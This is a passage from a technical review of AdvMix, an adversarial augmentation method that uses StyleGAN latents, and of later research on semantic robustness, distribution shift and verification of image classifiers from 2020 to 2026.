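Norm-bounded training at 4/255 raised accuracy under perturbation by 42 points, about three quarters of AdvMix's gain of 56, although it never trained on images with a changed fine style. RandMix trained only on such images and gained just 5 points. This is surprising if the score measures familiarity with unusual lighting and skin tones. One explanation is that the score partly measures resistance to gradient search. Norm-bounded training makes a classifier's output change less when a search slightly alters the image, however it does so, and RandMix has no such effect.

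How much norm-bounded training helped depended on the attribute. On attribute 3, norm-bounded training at 8/255 reached 62.71%, close to AdvMix's 69.55% and far above ordinary training's 3.31%. On attribute 4, norm-bounded training helped little, reaching at most 9.74%, compared with 0.23% for ordinary training and 47.95% for AdvMix.

A score of 0.23% means that almost every face has a fine style that changes the classifier's answer. Either the classifier relied heavily on something irrelevant, or the fine style does affect attribute 4 and some of the "errors" were correct answers. Readers cannot tell which without knowing the attribute's name.

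Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, showed that the second possibility is real. They trained classifiers for all 40 attributes on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 higher-quality CelebA images, using random fine styles from StyleGAN2, a method close to RandMix. This improved the classifiers for wavy hair and for whether a person looks young, but made those for black hair and brown hair worse, probably because the new style changed the hair colour and made the label wrong.

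### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Norm-bounded adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes this as a common drawback, and some researchers have argued that it is unavoidable for certain kinds of data. Gowal and colleagues concluded that accuracy is "not necessarily at odds with robustness" when the perturbations are semantic. Their CelebA results support this, since AdvMix beat ordinary training on both clean accuracy and robustness for all four attributes.

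The researchers also wrote that norm-bounded training "consistently trades off clean accuracy" for robustness, but "usually" would have been more accurate. In their table, it lowered clean accuracy in seven of eight comparisons (two radii on four attributes). The exception was smiling at 4/255, where it raised clean accuracy from 90.22% to 91.11%, second only to AdvMix.

The more general conclusion had precedents. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) had found that adversarial training improves accuracy on new images when the altered images stay realistic. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) then explained why this can happen, with a proof for rotations and shifts. Suppose the possible images fall into separate groups, each containing all the allowed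 variants of one picture, and that once the group is known, knowing the variant doesn't help predict the label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the most robust classifier is then also the most accurate. AdvMix's assumption about label-irrelevant latents serves much the same purpose. Norm balls don't divide images into such groups, because the balls around neighbouring images overlap, and those images can have different labels.

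With limited data, robustness training can raise or lower clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts. Clean accuracy rose from 95.48% to 96.03% on photographs of house numbers, which naturally appear at many angles, but fell from 92.11% to 91.76% on CIFAR10.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) discusses Nakkiran's proposal that the loss of accuracy comes from models too simple to be robust. Gowal and colleagues tested norm-bounded training only on a five-layer network, so the network's simplicity could also explain some of the accuracy loss they observed.

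### Limits of the design

The test under perturbation uses the same generator, latents and kind of search as AdvMix's training, but with more draws and steps. A high score shows that the training achieved its aim and that the result carries over to new faces. It gives little evidence of robustness to changes outside the fine style, and a better search might find more errors.

The paper's title refers to robustness "in the wild", but neither experiment used photographs collected separately under different conditions. For the digits, Gowal and colleagues created the shift between training and test data themselves. For CelebA, they inferred from AdvMix's improved clean accuracy that the training and test photographs probably differ slightly in fine style, but they did not measure this difference. Mixup also improved clean accuracy on three of the four attributes without targeting style, so AdvMix's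 gain could come partly from the general benefit of more varied training images.

The tables don't report the spread across training runs. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained nine combinations of network and dataset 50 times each and found standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.69 percentage points. If CelebA classifiers vary by similar amounts, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 1 point. AdvMix's lead of 2.07 points over ordinary training would then be hard to attribute to chance, especially as it beat ordinary training on every attribute. Its lead of 1.18 points over norm-bounded training is less certain, and CutMix's lead of 0.02 points on attribute 3 is too small to be meaningful.

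AdvMix also used data that most of the methods it was compared with lacked. Its face generator was trained on Flickr portraits, which Karras and colleagues described as far more varied in age, ethnicity and background than CelebA-HQ. RandMix used the same generator and gained only 0.14 points on smiling, so the extra data cannot explain AdvMix's result without the search. But no baseline was trained directly on the portraits, which would first have had to be labelled as smiling or not. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared real and generated training images in other settings and found that relevant real images from a generator's training data gave higher accuracy than the images it generated. It left robustness for later work.

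The experiments also lack a baseline classifier trained on StyleGAN's reconstructions of the photographs with their original style. Chai and colleagues included one, and found that training on these plain reconstructions helped more, on average, than adding random fine styles when they averaged each classifier's predictions over the test photograph and generated variants of it.

AdvMix's gain over RandMix could come from its extra draws, its gradient steps or both. AdvMix also used far more computation, since the published code generates 41 images for each training example, while RandMix needs one. The digit results suggest that gradients matter when useful variations are very rare, but no experiment tests this for faces.

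Yang and colleagues separated the benefit of picking the worst of several random draws from the benefit of gradient search for rotations and shifts, averaging over five runs. On CIFAR10, accuracy against the worst of 775 transformations was 58.29% after training on one random transformation per image and 71.17% after training on the worst of ten. When they added a penalty for giving different outputs to an image and its transformed copy, the worst of ten reached 75.9% and gradient search 77.8%. Most of the benefit thus came from picking the worst of several draws. The result may differ for faces, because a rotation and shift has three parameters while the fine style in AdvMix's code has 5,120, and ten random draws cover a much smaller part of that space.

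## What later research kept and dropped, 2020 to 2026

AdvMix takes its set of allowed changes from a generator trained on unlabelled portraits. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) objected that it is "not immediately obvious what this set will ultimately capture". StyleGAN's fine layers may control lighting, make-up, skin tone and other things at once, and nobody had specified which. Wong and Kolter proposed learning the set from examples of the change, then measuring how well the set matched those examples.

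### Learning a change from pairs of images

Their method needs pairs of images in which one is a changed version of the other, such as a room under two different lamps. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder on these pairs. Its encoder compares the two images and summarises the difference as a list of latents. Its decoder, g, receives the original image and the latents and tries to rebuild the changed image. The original already supplies the walls and furniture, so the latents only have to describe the lighting, and nobody has to split them into relevant and irrelevant parts. After training, the decoder can apply the same kinds of change to new images. The allowed variants of an image x are

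$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z, x) \;:\; \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

As in AdvMix's search, this is a norm ball in latent space, so the standard attacks and defences work inside it without modification.

Wong and Kolter defined two tests of quality, which they ran on pairs that the network had not seen:

- **Necessary subset.** For a real changed image x̃, some latents in the ball should produce a close match. A set that is too small fails this test, but a set containing every possible image would pass.
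- **Sufficient likelihood.** Latents drawn at random should give the real changed images a high probability. A set full of irrelevant images does badly here, because it spreads its probability too thinly.

They proved that an autoencoder with a low enough training loss satisfies both.

For lighting, they used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. No condition counts as the original, so they trained on random pairs from the same scene. They then trained networks to name the material at each pixel, such as fabric or plastic:

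| Training images | Accuracy in real test lighting | Accuracy in worst generated lighting |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| Real photographs in all lightings | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Random generated lighting | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst generated lighting | 41.7% | 35.4% |

Training on the worst lighting found by search gave 10.7 points more protection than training on randomly drawn lighting, without lowering accuracy in real lighting. This fits AdvMix's advantage over RandMix. But training on the real photographs gave the best accuracy in real lighting, 3.5 points above the search. Someone who has collected the pairs can train on them directly, and a generator then helps mainly against the worst case. The last column also favours the search, because the same generator produced both its training images and the test images.

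Using image pairs also did not fully solve the problem of altered images no longer matching their labels. At the limit of the allowed changes, the search started to produce shadows dark enough to hide objects in the scene.

When software makes the change, pairs of original and changed images are easy to produce. Wong and Kolter applied 12 corruptions, including fog and motion blur, to CIFAR10 photographs. Adversarial training on the learned set of changes reached 90.3% accuracy on corrupted test images, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training and 87.7% for training directly on the corrupted images. On three corruptions absent from training, it reached 89.9%, compared with 85.0% for direct training. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.2% to 94.6%.

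Pairs are much harder to obtain for the changes that interested Gowal and colleagues. A photographer can capture the same face with and without make-up, but not the same person with two natural skin tones. AdvMix avoids this problem but defines the changes less precisely.

### Searching the weights of a network

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021), also from DeepMind, kept AdvMix's search but dropped its split of the latent representation. Gowal and Timothy Mann worked on both methods. The new method, AdversarialAugment, starts with a network that turns one image into another, for example by sharpening a low-resolution photograph. Small changes to the network's weights distort its output in varied ways, such as shifting the colours. AdversarialAugment searches for the weight changes that most increase the classifier's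 loss, then trains the classifier on the resulting image.

If φᵢ is the list of weights in layer i and δᵢ the change to them, the allowed variants are

$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \{\, c_{\phi+\delta}(x) \;:\; \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \nu\,\|\phi_i\|_2 \ \text{for every layer } i \,\}$$

where c is the image-to-image network. Calian and colleagues found that ν = 0.015 worked well, which lets each layer's weights move by 1.5% of their length. A further check pulls the image back towards the original if the distortion is too severe. They pointed out that AdvMix would fit the same framework if one treated the weights as latents. Nobody has to know which weights affect the label, because the size limit is supposed to keep every change harmless.

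They tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five strengths to the CIFAR10 test images. The mean corruption error is the average error rate over all of them. The comparison includes two existing augmentations: AugMix, which combines standard image operations such as rotation and colour changes, and DeepAugment, which distorts image-to-image networks with hand-written random operations. The results with the best of their image-to-image networks were:

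| Other augmentation | Without AdversarialAugment | With AdversarialAugment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.37% | 15.47% |
| AugMix | 12.26% | 9.40% |
| DeepAugment | 11.94% | 12.37% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99% | 7.83% |

AdversarialAugment alone nearly halved the error, but either of the two methods that need less compute did better. Combining all three set a record by 0.16 points, though chance differences between training runs could easily explain that margin. The gain was larger on ImageNet, where adding a combination of four image-to-image networks to the other two methods lowered the corruption score from 70.05% to 62.90%. The ImageNet score weights each error by that of an older network, so it isn't comparable with the CIFAR figures. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell by 2.3 points.

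Dropping the split also left AdvMix's successor weak on lighting, the kind of change that AdvMix handled most naturally. Calian and colleagues studied local corruptions and noted that most image-to-image networks are poorly suited to changes that affect a whole image. When they tried to reproduce the 15 corruptions by adjusting the weights of two of their networks, brightness and snow were the only two that neither network could approximate well.

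### A comparison of 19 methods

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, asked which methods help when training and test images differ. The DeepMind team, which included three AdvMix authors, trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, ranging from simple drawn shapes to cell images from several hospitals.

For each dataset, they picked one property as the label and another as irrelevant. They then created three kinds of mismatch: a spurious correlation between the two properties; low-data drift, where some values of the irrelevant property are rare in training; and unseen data shift, where some values are missing from training. Gowal and colleagues had created the first two on a small scale with their coloured digits.

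Learned augmentation did best under spurious correlation. It was tested using CycleGAN, a generative model that translates images from one group to another, such as from one hospital's staining style to another's. Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift and was among the best under unseen data shift. No method was best in every case, and Wiles and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which would suit a given dataset. Even simple colour changes were essential on two of the datasets of rendered or photographed objects but harmful on the cell images.

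They also concluded that disentangling gave limited improvement, if any. This conclusion is not based on AdvMix, which was not among the 19 methods tested and appears only in the paper's literature review. The disentangling method they tested, a β-VAE, learned latents from images and trained a classifier on those latents, without generating new training images. AdvMix uses disentangled latents to produce augmentations, so it is more similar to the CycleGAN method that did well.

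Unlike AdvMix, CycleGAN needed each training image to be labelled with its irrelevant property, such as the hospital it came from. A second difference is that Wiles and colleagues left out the worst-case objective that had accompanied CycleGAN in earlier work, so that they could measure the augmentation alone. Their results support generated variation as a remedy for spurious correlation, but they don't show whether searching for the worst variation helps.

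### Describing changes in words

By 2022, text-to-image models could generate a wide range of scenes from short descriptions. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used these models to test classifiers rather than train them. They considered earlier approaches based on latents, including AdvMix, hard to automate because it is unclear which latents correspond to which parts of an image. Text descriptions avoid this problem because anyone can read what is being changed.

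Their procedure looks for descriptions that make a classifier fail unusually often. To test it on flies, they:

1. Generated images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and counted how often the classifier took the fly for a bee.
2. Gave the misclassified images to a captioning model, which described details such as the background and what the fly was sitting on.
3. Generated new images from these longer descriptions and measured the error rate again.
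4. Tried each sentence of the description separately to find the shortest one that still caused errors.

The important sentence was "it is on a flower". ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, mistook 0.0014% of generated flies for bees, but 0.72% of those on flowers, 497 times the rate. The researchers needed about 1.4 million plain flies to collect 20 such errors, but only about 2,800 flies on flowers. The classifier had apparently learned that insects on flowers are bees. The researchers chose "bee" as the error to investigate, but they didn't have to guess this spurious correlation beforehand.

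Some of these errors may belong to the image generator. It drew the wrong object in 1.45% of images even for unambiguous prompts, which is more than 0.72%, so a few of the "flies" on flowers may have been bees. Wiles and colleagues therefore collected real photographs through Google Image Search. The classifier mistook none of 30 flies for bees, but it mistook two of 30 flies on flowers for bees. This is consistent with the result from generated images, but a difference of two photographs could be chance. Wiles and colleagues also acknowledged that the method can reveal failures but can't show that none remain.

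Other researchers continued to build tests from latents. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, and gave it the class as a separate input. They trained classifiers on images from one region of the latent space and tested them on images from increasingly distant regions. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, even when people could hardly see a difference between the two sets. Standard augmentation reduced the drop to about 10 points, and doubling the number of training images hardly helped.

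### Training and testing with generated changes in 2026

The closest recent method to AdvMix comes from face recognition, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained such systems on faces they altered through the latents of StyleGAN3, a later version of AdvMix's generator. They do not cite AdvMix, and they describe StyleAT as the first defence for face recognition against general semantic attacks, which change attributes such as age, pose or expression.

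Like AdvMix, StyleAT starts from latents that reproduce each photograph. But its search can move all the latents, not just those for fine style, in any direction up to a total distance β. Pose and expression can therefore change too, and only this limit preserves the person's identity. The search took three steps in training and 30 in testing. Training also included small pixel changes, because Shapira and colleagues had found that DiffPrivate, a leading diffusion-based attack, relied partly on hidden pixel noise.

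The tests used 372 pairs of photographs from two collections. At β = 2, StyleAT raised the share of pairs that one system still matched correctly from 70.8% to 84.3% on the first collection (about 29 more of 216 pairs) and from 59.6% to 65.4% on the second (about 9 more of 156). It also helped against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in its training. At a medium attack strength, the same system improved from 71.8% to 86.6% on the first collection. Accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed above 99%. This is better evidence than AdvMix had, because a different generator produced the second attack. But the tests covered only failures to recognise the same person, not attempts to pass as someone else.

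At β = 3, people also became much worse at recognising the altered faces. Shapira and colleagues trained at this setting, so the labels may again be wrong for some of their training images, in which people might see a different person.

Text-guided testing now searches for the worst case again, as AdvMix did. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, started with captions such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposed ten additions, each introducing another object, changing the dragonfly's appearance or changing the setting. A filter removed implausible captions, a diffusion model generated images from the rest, and an object detector discarded images in which it could not find a dragonfly. The researchers kept the remaining image with the highest loss for a ResNet-50 classifier, then repeated the process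 with its caption, for three rounds in total.

The images also fooled stronger classifiers. In two sets of runs on ImageNet classes, the average accuracy of four classifiers fell from 74% to 77% after one round to between 24% and 32% after three. Generated images without additions lowered accuracy by no more than 1%, so their artificial look does not explain the drop. Neither norm-bounded adversarial training nor methods designed for larger shifts gave a significant improvement.

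Part of the drop is probably due to the test rather than the classifiers. Seven people checked 699 images and did not see the object in 79 that the detector had accepted. Those 79 make up at least 13% of the accepted images, and a search for high loss may select such images more often. Additional objects also caused most of the drop. A classifier that has to give one answer may name the hot-air balloon behind the dragonfly, which is a fair description of the picture. Still, these problems seem too small to explain a loss of more than 40 points between the first round and the third.

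Sivakumar and colleagues cite neither AdvMix nor the 2022 work of Wiles and colleagues, and they did not train classifiers on their images. Research that uses diffusion models to train classifiers has often kept to small pixel changes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, uses a diffusion model's internal features to improve adversarial training, but its perturbations are still imperceptible.

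### Proofs about generated images

The formal proof that DeepMind's 2019 post had asked for needs a mathematical description of realistic inputs. A generator provides one: if C is a region of latent space and Y the set of permitted outputs, the specification becomes

$$f(\mathrm{dec}(z)) \in Y \quad \text{for every } z \in C$$

The generator and the classifier f together form one larger network, so a verification tool can treat the latents as its input.

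Wong and Kolter obtained a probabilistic guarantee of this kind with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the latents many times and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. If the majority is large enough, no change within a certain distance can overturn it, except with a small probability that the tester chooses. They guaranteed a correct answer for 12.4% of pixels against the milder half of the lighting changes. The smoothed classifier's accuracy in real test lighting was 30.7%, compared with 41.7% for their adversarially trained network. On the CIFAR10 corruptions, they could not certify any image at a radius that covered three quarters of the changes.

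*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies exact verification to networks that steer a car from camera images. Its method, SEVIN, groups the latents of images that call for similar driving actions and encloses each group in a region with flat sides. A verification tool then checks the network over a whole region at once. To cover realistic changes, SEVIN learns the latents from images with altered brightness or motion blur and requires the same actions as before. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it would not cover a real camera image with a kind of glare that the generator never learned.
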